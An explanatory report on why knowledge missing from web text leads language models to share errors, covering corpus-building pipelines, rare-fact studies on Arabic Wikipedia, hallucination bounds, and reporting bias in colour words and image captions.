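# Knowledge missing from web text and the errors language models share because of it

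## What models learn from, and why some knowledge never reaches the web

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of material called the training corpus. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve later predictions. The model learns facts, grammar and habits of reasoning this way. For frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given time, the corpus now contains more than ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It also includes images, recordings and data that developers buy, but much of it still comes from web pages.

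Web pages record what people know unevenly. A loom repairer, a speaker of a language without newspapers and a chemist with unpublished failed experiments all know things that no web page contains. A model that learned from the web may not know these things, or may give a plausible but wrong answer when asked about them. Users often check one model's answer by asking another, but this doesn't reveal an error or gap in knowledge that both models share. In this report, a blind spot is such an error or gap shared by models from different developers.

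### From web page to training text

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that copies pages from the public web and gives the copies away. It archived 2.10 billion pages for June 2026. Its software finds pages by following links, guided by a measure called harmonic centrality. For a site v, this is H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), where u runs over all other sites and d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A site scores higher when fewer links separate it from the others. A village choir's site, which hardly anyone links to, is usually a few links further out than a national newspaper's and so ranks below it. Software that follows links may never find a site that nobody links to, so some pages can be lost before anyone has examined their text.

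Developers also run their own crawlers, which do not reach pages with restricted access. OpenAI did not design its crawler to get past paywalls or into password-protected pages, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes much the same policy.

No frontier developer publishes the rest of its procedure in detail. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) give the best public account of the later steps in *FineWeb2*, which describes how they built an open corpus in more than 1,000 languages from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first used a block list to drop adult sites and a program to extract the text from each page's code.

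The next step is language identification, in which a small, fast classifier predicts the main language of each page and attaches a confidence score. It can only assign the labels it has, and people speak over 7,000 languages. Many popular classifiers have about 200 labels or fewer; the one that Penedo and colleagues chose has 1,880. A page in a language without a label is either discarded or filed under another language. Languages with a label can lose pages too. For Swahili, the model learned best when the team threw away almost 65% of the pages classified as Swahili, presumably including some that really were Swahili. For some small languages, misfiled pages from a larger related language made up more than 90% of the corpus.

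Published accuracy figures understate this problem, because developers mostly test classifiers on clean, translated sentences. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label real web text instead. The classifier used for FineWeb2 scored 96.5 out of 100 on a standard clean test and 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages for which it has a label. Language identification is the step that harms minority languages most. The text that passes it often comes from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Varieties of a large language also get mixed together, as *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) notes in arguing for a separate corpus of European Portuguese.

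Quality filtering removes pages that look like junk. Some filters are simple rules about repeated words or how many lines end in punctuation, and Penedo and colleagues set several of the cut-offs from the statistics of Wikipedia. Others are classifiers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes training one on a chosen body of reference text labelled good and ordinary web text labelled bad. The filter then keeps pages that resemble the reference text. Many developers chose Wikipedia, books and newswire as the reference text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) criticises this choice as a value judgement treated as a neutral technical step.

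Filtering affects informal text most. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 automatic filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to discard African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, than the mainstream English of white Americans. However, most of the filters rated transcripts of natural conversation above tweets and song lyrics in the same variety. Such transcripts are scarce online to begin with, so for everyday speech, this scarcity may matter more than filtering.

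The next step is removing duplicates, though some pipelines, such as FineWeb2's, do this before the quality filter. The standard method, MinHash, catches near-copies as well as exact ones. Penedo and colleagues computed 14 groups of eight fingerprints from each page's five-word sequences, and counted two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agreed in at least one group. If two pages share a fraction s of their combined distinct sequences, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% when s is one half and 92% when it is four fifths. This step always keeps one copy, so it seldom removes a fact entirely.

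The last step, mixing, sets how often the model will see each source, and it can undo some of the levelling. Penedo and colleagues repeated some documents up to ten times, with weights based on how many copies the web had held. Pages with a moderate number of copies tended to pass the quality filter and got the high weights. In French, pages that existed only once failed the filter more often than average and got a weight of one. Most other languages the team checked showed a similar pattern. The model may therefore see a fact from a moderately copied page ten times but a fact from a single obscure page only once, even if that page survives every filter. It is unknown whether frontier developers weight their data this way.

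### What frontier models learn from besides web text

Current models no longer learn only from the web, so none of this settles what they know. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of training content for each new general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template for these summaries covers types of content, size within broad ranges, and sources.

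For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI lists many sources besides Common Crawl and its own crawl. The company has access to partner organisations' non-public archives and to private datasets from other third parties. It used more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly in the form of transcripts and captions. It also trained the model on conversations from ChatGPT users who had not opted out, and on examples of office and professional work that it paid experienced people to write. It added synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, in part to supplement languages and subjects where real data are scarce.

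Anthropic reports a different mixture for Claude Opus 5. It includes licensed and private datasets, synthetic data, chats from consenting users and "acquired physical texts" (print), but no audio or video. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists speech recordings, video, user chats and material from the company's own workforce, but does not name any datasets.

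Models also learn by practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as fixing a program or solving a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists data for this kind of training alongside examples of how to follow instructions and human judgements of which answer is better. This way, a model can learn skills that no document spells out, if someone has built the task and a way to score it.

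So a fact can be missing from the web but present in the model. It is very hard for outsiders to tell how often that happens. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers have to state whether they used a kind of source, but not how much of it. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gives the summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness.

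The extra sources also have limits. Transcripts add speech, but only speech that somebody recorded and shared. In a language with little available text, synthetic text can give a model more examples of the grammar, but it can't supply local customs that were missing from the data used to train the model that generated it. Developers probably commission data where there are paying customers.

### Why knowledge is missing

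*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), sorts poorly covered knowledge by subject: languages and dialects, cultures, specialist fields, and periods of time. Sorting by cause is more useful for deciding what to do about a gap, because knowing the cause usually suggests a remedy. Six causes account for most gaps.

- Nobody has put it into words. A potter feels when the clay is about to collapse and could not write down how (this is tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not put, or cannot fully put, into words).
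- People say it but do not write it. A grandmother teaches a remedy for fever to her granddaughter aloud, as her own grandmother did.
- It exists in writing, in a language with little presence online. A farming manual sits in print in a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it.
- It exists in writing, but privately. A factory's maintenance log records which pump fails every winter.
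- It is too obvious to write. Hardly anyone reports that a wet towel weighs more than a dry one, because of reporting bias, the tendency to write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted.
- It is online, but rare. One page on one site gives the name of a small town's mayor in 1931, a typical fact of the long tail, the very many facts that each appear only a few times in a corpus.

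The causes overlap. A healer's knowledge may be part speech and part manual skill, and the speech may all be in a low-resource language, so recording or translation alone would recover only some of it. Rare facts differ from the other missing knowledge because they are on the web, but in practice models don't learn them reliably.

### Four states of a fact

A wrong answer does not show where the knowledge went missing. For example, a model might wrongly say that the ferry to a small island runs on the feast day of the island's patron saint.

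The fact may be absent from the web. Every islander knows it and nobody has posted it.

Knowledge may also be on the web but not be learned. The town hall may have posted a notice, but a filter discarded the page, or the page entered the corpus but had too little effect on the model. Badhe and colleagues explain that the average adjustment a fact causes during training is proportional to how often the fact occurs, and that adjustments from more common text can overwrite it.

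The model may instead have learned the fact but be unable to recall it, that is, to produce it from what it stored in training without looking it up. In that case, the model completes the sentence correctly when given the opening of the notice, but fails when asked directly which day the ferry stays in port. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They asked a model each question several times and calculated the share of gradable answers that were correct. A fact counts as stored if that share exceeds one half on at least one prompt that reproduces the original context, and as known only if it exceeds one half on each of four direct questions, which vary in wording and direction. Frontier models had stored 95–98% of a set of facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of the set without extra reasoning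 time. Wikipedia is about the most favourable source there is, so models would probably store and recall a smaller share of the facts in a town hall's notice.

Finally, a model may recall the fact but misapply it. For example, it may correctly name the day the ferry doesn't run when asked, then plan a trip that depends on the ferry that day. Badhe and colleagues mention a similar documented case, in which models handled messages in Indian languages worse when the writer used Latin letters, even where the models seemed to have understood the writer's intent.

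The distinction matters most for models that can search the web, as many assistants now do. Search can supply a fact that is online but that the model didn't learn or can't recall, provided the search engine has indexed the notice and the model searches in the islanders' language. If nobody posted the fact, search can't find it, and someone has to ask the islanders. Search also does little to prevent misapplication, because the model already had the fact.

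### Why different developers' models might share gaps

Competing developers start from much of the same web text. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source, as do most of the providers whose summaries AIAL reviewed in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Of the thirteen open corpora and variants that Deas and colleagues list, eleven drew at least 78% of their documents from Common Crawl. Builders of open corpora also reuse one another's language classifiers and ideas of what counts as good text, so if one pipeline drops a page, there is a fair chance the next will too.

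If a fact is missing from every model's training data, the models may all give the same wrong answer. Training rewards a likely continuation, and without the specific fact, the likely continuation follows the general pattern. For example, most ferries run every day. If the notice about a ferry that doesn't is missing from the training data, several models could all answer that it runs daily, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

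This is a hypothesis, and there are decent reasons to doubt it. The private parts of the corpora differ, perhaps a lot, and one developer's purchased archive or million hours of video may cover what another lacks. Outsiders cannot check this because, according to AIAL, most providers do not state which version of Common Crawl they used and none lists the websites it crawled. Models could also make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for anyone, or because developers train on similar tasks and sometimes on the output of other companies' models. If the hypothesis is right, error correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far two models err on the same questions, should be higher for subjects the web covers thinly than for equally difficult subjects it covers well. If it is just as high for both, the shared web is probably not the main cause.

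## Facts that are online but rare: 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia

Rare facts are a good first test of whether thin web coverage causes shared errors. They are on the web, unlike a grandmother's remedy or a factory's maintenance log, so researchers can count how often each one occurs and compare the count with models' answers.

### Accuracy rises with repetition

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question. They ran a program over several open corpora to tag the people, places and things that each document mentions. For a question about the city of Dante's birth, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough, and when the team read a sample of 300 such documents, only about 60% contained anything useful. Still, models answered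 more accurately when more documents were relevant. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

Models seem to learn a fact because it is repeated in their training data, not just because questions about common facts are easier. People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with few relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model was already getting most of those wrong.

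*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) confirmed the link on small models whose whole training corpus is public. Models with about two billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents supported the answer as when five or fewer did. On two sets of questions, one of these models scored about 20% and 11% when the answers were in the corpus, but 0.8% and 1.5% when Gu and colleagues could not find the answers there.

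### Facts seen once set a floor on errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that some errors on rare facts follow from the statistics of the corpus, however well the model is designed. It uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a million birthday notices are drawn at random, and 200,000 of them name a person who appears in no other notice in the sample. Then roughly 20% of further notices will name somebody new.

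Suppose a model learns from those notices and is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. About a fifth of the birthdays the model generates should then be ones it has not seen. Nothing in the corpus indicates which of the 365 dates is right for a new person, so nearly all of that fifth will be false. Ordinary next-word training pushes a model towards calibration, because a systematic mismatch would make its predictions worse.

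Collecting more text may not remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of them that contain the only answer to their question, and E the number of plausible wrong answers to each question. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

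s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the two middle terms come to 0.5% and 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of answers wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed floor drops to about 8%, because the estimate is less certain. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do about as well as the floor allows, with an error rate of roughly 20% in the larger case.

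The floor applies to a model straight after next-word training. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a date, but it makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance.

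The argument also assumes that users' questions resemble a random draw from the corpus. Turing's method estimates how much new material the next page from the same source will contain, but it gives no information about what the source never contains. If the fishermen on an island know the quirks of a thousand boats and have never written them down, none of those facts appears in the corpus and none adds to s. A low s would therefore not imply a low error rate on questions about the boats. The theorem covers knowledge that is rare on the web but not knowledge that is missing from it, for which the error rate could be much higher.

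Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, so those errors must have another cause, such as a model with too little capacity. Their argument also depends on false statements far outnumbering true ones. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the original bound gives no information once the corpus is too large relative to the number of statements, true or false, missing from it.

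### What five open models know about Arab culture

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of what models know about rare facts. It uses 791,060 facts about Arab culture from a July 2025 copy of Arabic Wikipedia, covering 13 subjects and ten levels of popularity, measured by page views. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that the study did not test, wrote one question about each fact in Arabic and another, independently, in English. Each question is stored with the article sentence that supports its answer, and a language model checked every fact against its sentence.

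The team put the questions to Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B from Google, Qwen3.6-35B from Alibaba and gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI. The number before the B is the parameter count in billions. Each model answered each question eight times in each language, with some randomness so that its answers could vary. A fact counted as known if at least six of the eight answers (75%) were right, weak if two to five were right (at least 25%), and unknown if fewer than two were right.

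A program marked an answer right if it contained the expected words. English spellings of Arabic names vary, so the program also accepted alternative spellings. In a pilot with 200 English questions, this raised the number of facts counted as known from 6 to 30. When other models re-marked samples of the answers, they disagreed with the program on an estimated 4.6% to 13.4% of all answers, depending on the model tested. In most of these disagreements, the program had rejected a right answer, so the published figures somewhat understate what the tested models know.

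The share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even in the most popular tenth of facts, it never fell below 58%. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, the share was 91% at one end of the popularity scale and 82% at the other, a small difference given how much repetition matters. One likely reason is that page views measure interest in an article, while the question may be about a detail that few other pages repeat.

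Larger models did better, but not by much. Gemma-4-31B, which has 2.6 times as many parameters as Gemma-4-12B, recalled about twice as many of the facts in Arabic (12.9% against 6.5%), but it still failed to recall 83% of the facts.

Longer reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helped less. It raised the known share for Gemma-4-12B from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. On a subset of the facts, gpt-oss-120B's high reasoning setting used about 20 times as many tokens as its low setting and raised the known share in Arabic from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English, the high setting did slightly worse than the medium one. Both models reasoned about twice as long over facts they did not know as over facts they did, and this longer reasoning nearly always ended in a wrong answer.

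The models' answers seldom indicated that they were guesses. When answering directly in Arabic, Gemma-4-12B was right 8.5% of the time, declined to answer about 1% of the time and was confidently wrong in the remaining 90%. For about half of the facts unknown to Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of its eight answers in Arabic expressed doubt, compared with only 5% in English.

### How much of the overlap is chance

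The study's title comes from a comparison between models using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. Across the nine pairs of models from different developers, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for the facts the models didn't know and 0.16 to 0.61 for the facts they knew. The models appear to lack mostly the same facts, while the facts they know vary more from model to model.

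Large sets overlap a lot by chance, though. Suppose two models each know 100 facts out of the same 1,000. If what one knows is independent of what the other knows, they will have about 10 facts in common. Now suppose they have 40 in common.

| | Expected by chance | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both models know the fact | 10 | 40 |
| Only one knows it | 180 | 120 |
| Neither knows it | 810 | 840 |
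| Overlap of the known sets | 10/190 = 0.05 | 40/160 = 0.25 |
| Overlap of the unknown sets | 810/990 = 0.82 | 840/960 = 0.88 |

The raw figures in the last column resemble those of Aijaz and colleagues, with high overlap for the unknown facts and low overlap for the known ones. But the known sets overlap nearly five times as much as chance would predict, and the unknown sets only 1.07 times as much. In the real data, these ratios are 5 to 12 for the known sets and 1.1 to 1.6 for the unknown sets.

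These ratios can mislead too. Two identical unknown sets of 900 facts would have an overlap of 1, which is only 1.22 times the chance level, so the ratio for large sets can never be impressive. Error correlation avoids both problems, because it comes out the same whether one counts right answers or wrong ones. In the example it is 0.33. The agreement about what is known and the agreement about what is unknown are the same fact, seen from two sides. (In the real data, the weak facts in between make this slightly inexact.)

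Aijaz and colleagues publish the chance levels and defend the raw figures on practical grounds, since a developer may want to use one model's list of unknown facts to predict another's. That is reasonable, but the raw figures don't show that models are more alike in the facts they miss than in the facts they know. The models do differ in which rare facts they learn. When the team retested Gemma-4-12B on a sample of the facts, the sets of facts it knew in the two tests overlapped by 0.87, well above the figure for any pair of models from different developers.

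So the facts unknown to different models overlap more than chance predicts, but only moderately. Aijaz and colleagues suggest a shared gap in the training data, though they did not examine the models' corpora. The facts are more likely to be rare in every corpus than completely absent, because developers of open models routinely train on Arabic Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in five separately built corpora, and the rankings were very similar (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Their corpora were mainly English, but the same could well hold for Arabic. Some of the overlap could also come from differences in difficulty, because a minor football club's founding year is harder for any model to guess than the country it plays in.

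Two models that lack the same fact may give different wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles with three different years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that successive versions of GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer about rare facts less than 10% of the time. Comparing models' answers will therefore often show that they don't know an arbitrary name or date. It is less likely to help where there is an obvious default answer, as with the ferry that runs every day except one.

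### Missing, or stored and out of reach

Aijaz and colleagues tested none of the leading closed models, which know considerably more. Li tested 201 models, including closed ones, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. In the sixth tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models, scored 17% without reasoning. In the seventh tier, the best models scored 22% to 28%, partly because that tier was built from questions that a series of reference models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed.

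Size explains most of the differences between open models. In Li's data, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points, and newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size. Reasoning added 2.3 points on average and nothing in the most obscure tier.

Results from Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, seem to contradict this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed their storage test on nearly all of 2,150 facts and failed mainly at recall. The pattern held for less popular pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 85% of those from the most-viewed.

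If the same were true of the Arabic facts, most of the "unknown" ones would be stored but hard to recall. Aijaz and colleagues give two reasons to think they are missing instead. For 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, the right answer appeared in none of the eight attempts. A simple classifier could also tell known facts from unknown ones using a model's internal state before it answered. Neither reason is conclusive, because a stored fact that is hard to recall could also fail to appear in eight direct attempts, and the classifier could detect that a model is about to fail without showing why. The team partly concedes this, saying that the gap is real for practical purposes either way.

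The effect of reasoning is better evidence. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that were not stored. In the Arabic test, reasoning raised Gemma-4-12B's known share by 2.5 points, which is about 3% of the facts it had not known. The two studies define knowing differently, so the comparison is rough, but 3% is much closer to the result expected for facts that were never stored. Calderon and colleagues also found many storage failures in small open models. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had not stored 23% of the facts they tested, and the one-billion version had not stored 85%.

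The two studies are therefore compatible. Aijaz and colleagues show that open models of up to 120 billion parameters cannot answer most questions about Arab culture, probably because they never stored the facts. Calderon and colleagues show that much stronger models have stored nearly all of the tested facts, which the team calls "relatively prominent". Their estimate of 95% to 98% may be slightly too high, because a strong model can sometimes work out an answer from the surrounding text, although the team tried to remove guessable facts.

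Neither study shows whether frontier models have stored obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia. The source articles are public, so someone could find out by running the storage test on a sample of the Arabic facts. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full set of tests at about $500 per frontier model. Until someone does this, it would be wrong to quote the 67% to 93% as a measure of what the best models lack, or the 95% to 98% as proof that they lack almost nothing. Both studies draw on Wikipedia, and the Arabic one covers a single region, whereas the INCLUDE-2.0 benchmark covers 86 countries.

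### When sources disagree about a rare fact

Sometimes a model recalls a rare fact but not everything sources report about it. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They found the disagreements in web pages that score poorly on a common quality filter, and kept a question only if authoritative sources supported both answers. They tested 32 models, six of them closed, without search.

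The three best models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed outright on only 2% to 3% of the questions but gave both answers on only about half. These results do not show that the best models know obscure facts in general, because Mother Teresa's birthday is not obscure and the need for authoritative sources favours well-documented subjects.

Pan and colleagues counted the documents that supported each answer in one public corpus. Models were more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one. Extra support for the more common answer was mainly associated with giving one answer instead of none. On 206 questions, no model gave both answers. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented dissertation title. Several models may all give the better-known date, which some sources do support, and a user who compares them would not learn that the date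 is disputed.

### What happened when a developer added the missing pages

In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new model, the Russian company Yandex checked how many useful web pages had reached its training data. The team searched the web for pages that would help to answer a set of factual questions, then looked for those pages in the company's corpus. Only 35% were in the final training data. Filters had removed 24%, and the remaining 41% had never been in the raw corpus.

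The team then doubled the size of its raw corpus and improved its filters. At first, longer training on the larger corpus did not bring the expected gains, and sometimes the model scored lower than after shorter runs. The team attributed this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of what the model read. Going through the whole corpus more times did not solve the problem.

Rewriting helped more. Models restated the same fact in different settings, for example as a guide telling tourists on a riverboat when Peter I founded Saint Petersburg. In a small experiment on encyclopedia pages that contained the answers, repeating the original text gave a score of 59.5%, and adding rewrites and questions raised it by 6.9 points. Some methods that worked in small experiments stopped helping at a larger scale. A longer training run with all the corpus improvements combined gained about 5 points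 on a test of factual questions.

That is a modest gain for a lot of work, and looking up a rare fact usually helps more. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right paragraph from Wikipedia, questions about rare facts were no harder than the rest. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that search would raise Gemma-4-12B's score on the Arabic questions from 8.5% to 87% if it always found the supporting sentence. Training data still matters, though. Even when Gu and colleagues gave their small models a passage containing the answer, the models did better if the answer had been common in the training data.

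## What people do not bother to write: the colours of ordinary things

A model can look up a rare fact it never learned, because somebody once posted it. Search helps less with very common knowledge. Hardly anyone writes down that bananas are yellow, that people breathe, or that a car has to be at the car wash before anyone can wash it, because everyone already knows these things. If another billion people started posting online, they would leave out much the same things, because the omission comes from how people communicate.

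### Why word counts mislead

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured the effect in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Words in the text | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

If these counts reflected how often things happen, murder would be almost four times as common as breathing, and lateness 15 times as common as punctuality. Similarly, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

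Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias. They explain it partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that people say as much as the listener needs and no more. Someone may mention that a pencil is blue but will rarely mention that one is yellow, because the listener would assume it. People also write about what matters to them, so someone reporting on a forest fire describes the burnt homes but not the chipmunks.

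Obvious facts still leave traces in text. "Both my legs hurt" only makes sense if people normally have two legs, and people remark that a dropped glass didn't break because dropped glasses usually do. Gordon and Van Durme proposed searching for such sentences. How much reporting bias harms a language model depends largely on whether the model learns from these traces on its own.

### The colour experiment

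Colour is a convenient test because people agree about it and researchers can count colour words. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked paid online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of the eleven basic English colours. The workers saw only the objects' names. The team scaled each set of ratings to add up to one. Every batch included spinach, and the team rejected any batch in which the worker's scaled ratings made spinach 50% green or less. Of the objects, 198 had one typical colour (carrots), 208 had a few (apples) and 115 could be any colour (shirts).

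The team then counted how often each colour word came before each object in Google's collection of digitised books. "Green banana" appeared more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Objects with one typical colour appeared with a colour word 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that could be any colour.

Paik and colleagues then tested 14 text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. They gave each model sentences such as "Most bananas are ...", compared the probabilities of the eleven colours, and kept the best-scoring sentence for each object. For objects with one typical colour, the best model in each family ranked the right colour first only 34% to 43% of the time. Picking the colour with the highest count in the books was right 44% of the time. The models had mostly learned how people write about colour, since their rankings agreed more closely with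 the book counts (63) than with people (40), on a scale where 100 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

Paik and colleagues also concluded that models do worst on objects with one typical colour. This is less certain, because the models' agreement with people was only about three points lower for those objects than for objects that can be any colour, and that agreement varied widely from object to object.

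To see whether training on pictures helps, the team tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP cannot complete sentences, so the team trained a small network to predict the colours of objects from each model's internal state. They trained it on up to 311 objects and tested it on others. CLIP scored 64, compared with 54 for GPT-2 and 55 for RoBERTa.

### Larger text-only models got the colours right

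These scores are now out of date. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues ran the colour test on much larger models that had also learned only from text (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022). The table gives their results for GPT-3 on objects with one typical colour, after the model was given five worked examples. The parameter counts are outside estimates.

| Parameters | Right colour first | Agreement with people | Agreement with book counts |
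|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 20% | 22 | 42 |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 35 | 50 |
| 6.7 billion | 54% | 47 | 56 |
| 175 billion | 82% | 60 | 53 |

The smaller models' answers were closer to the word counts than to people's answers, while the reverse was true of the largest. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 81% with worked examples and 53% without them. Of ten PaLM errors that Liu and colleagues discuss, only one was a clear mistake (red picnic baskets), and most of the others came from ambiguous questions.

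So for colour, scale did overcome reporting bias, though it is less clear how. Models may have learned from the traces that Gordon and Van Durme described. Longer passages may also have stated the colour outright, and Liu and colleagues would have missed these statements because they counted only colour words close to the object's name. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) points to another source, the colour codes in web pages, which are in the same files as the visible text.

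People can learn a good deal about appearance from words too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that people born blind agree with sighted people about most aspects of how animals look, but differ on colour. Sight also provides much more than the ability to name a typical colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. Models without sensory training matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory or movement-related features.

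Researchers now also use colour to study whether a model can distinguish an object's usual colour from its colour in a picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), for example, pairs a picture of a blue strawberry with two questions, one about the colour of that strawberry and one about the usual colour of strawberries.

### Captions leave out the obvious too

A photograph of a banana shows its colour even if the caption doesn't mention it. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that colour is an easy case because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse. The hour before a football match, by contrast, looks nothing like the hour before an exam, so a model can hardly learn "before" from pictures unless captions use the word. Caption writers follow Grice's rule like everyone else, so they write that they are at the game and don't mention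 that 37 people are standing behind a field.

Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion captioned web images, for words about position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand to see whether the word described the picture. They estimate that 0.1% of captions describe where things are relative to each other, 1.7% give a count, 0.1% describe what is absent or not the case, and 0.2% place the picture before or after something. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Even 0.1% of two billion is about two million captions, so rarity alone doesn't prove that a model couldn't learn from them.

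The team therefore tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, with different numbers of parameters and amounts of training data. Increasing scale did not help with position or time and barely helped with negation. The team gives exact scores for five versions, which chose the right position 26% to 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Counting improved with scale, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

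Kamath and colleagues also tested a version trained with additional captions translated from other languages. It did worse than the original on three of the four skills and slightly better on negation, which they take as evidence that speakers of all languages leave out the same things. That is plausible, but one pair of small models is weak evidence for it. The largest drop was in counting, and the counting test came from LAION captions, which may have favoured the original model.

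The study's title also claims more than the experiment supports. OpenCLIP learns by matching whole captions to images, while current assistants generate text and learn from many other kinds of data. In the same study, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored 98% on position, 97% on time, 88% on counting and 65% on negation. Outsiders can't tell how much of this performance came from scale and how much from data that OpenAI collected on purpose.

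### Asking people to state the obvious

If captions lack these things because writers see no reason to mention them, writers should include them when given a reason. Kamath and colleagues had paid workers caption 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets. The COCO instructions ask for none of the four kinds of information, and the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions ask for positions and counts. The team wrote the fourth set, which asks for all four kinds.

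| Captions that mention | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Count | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

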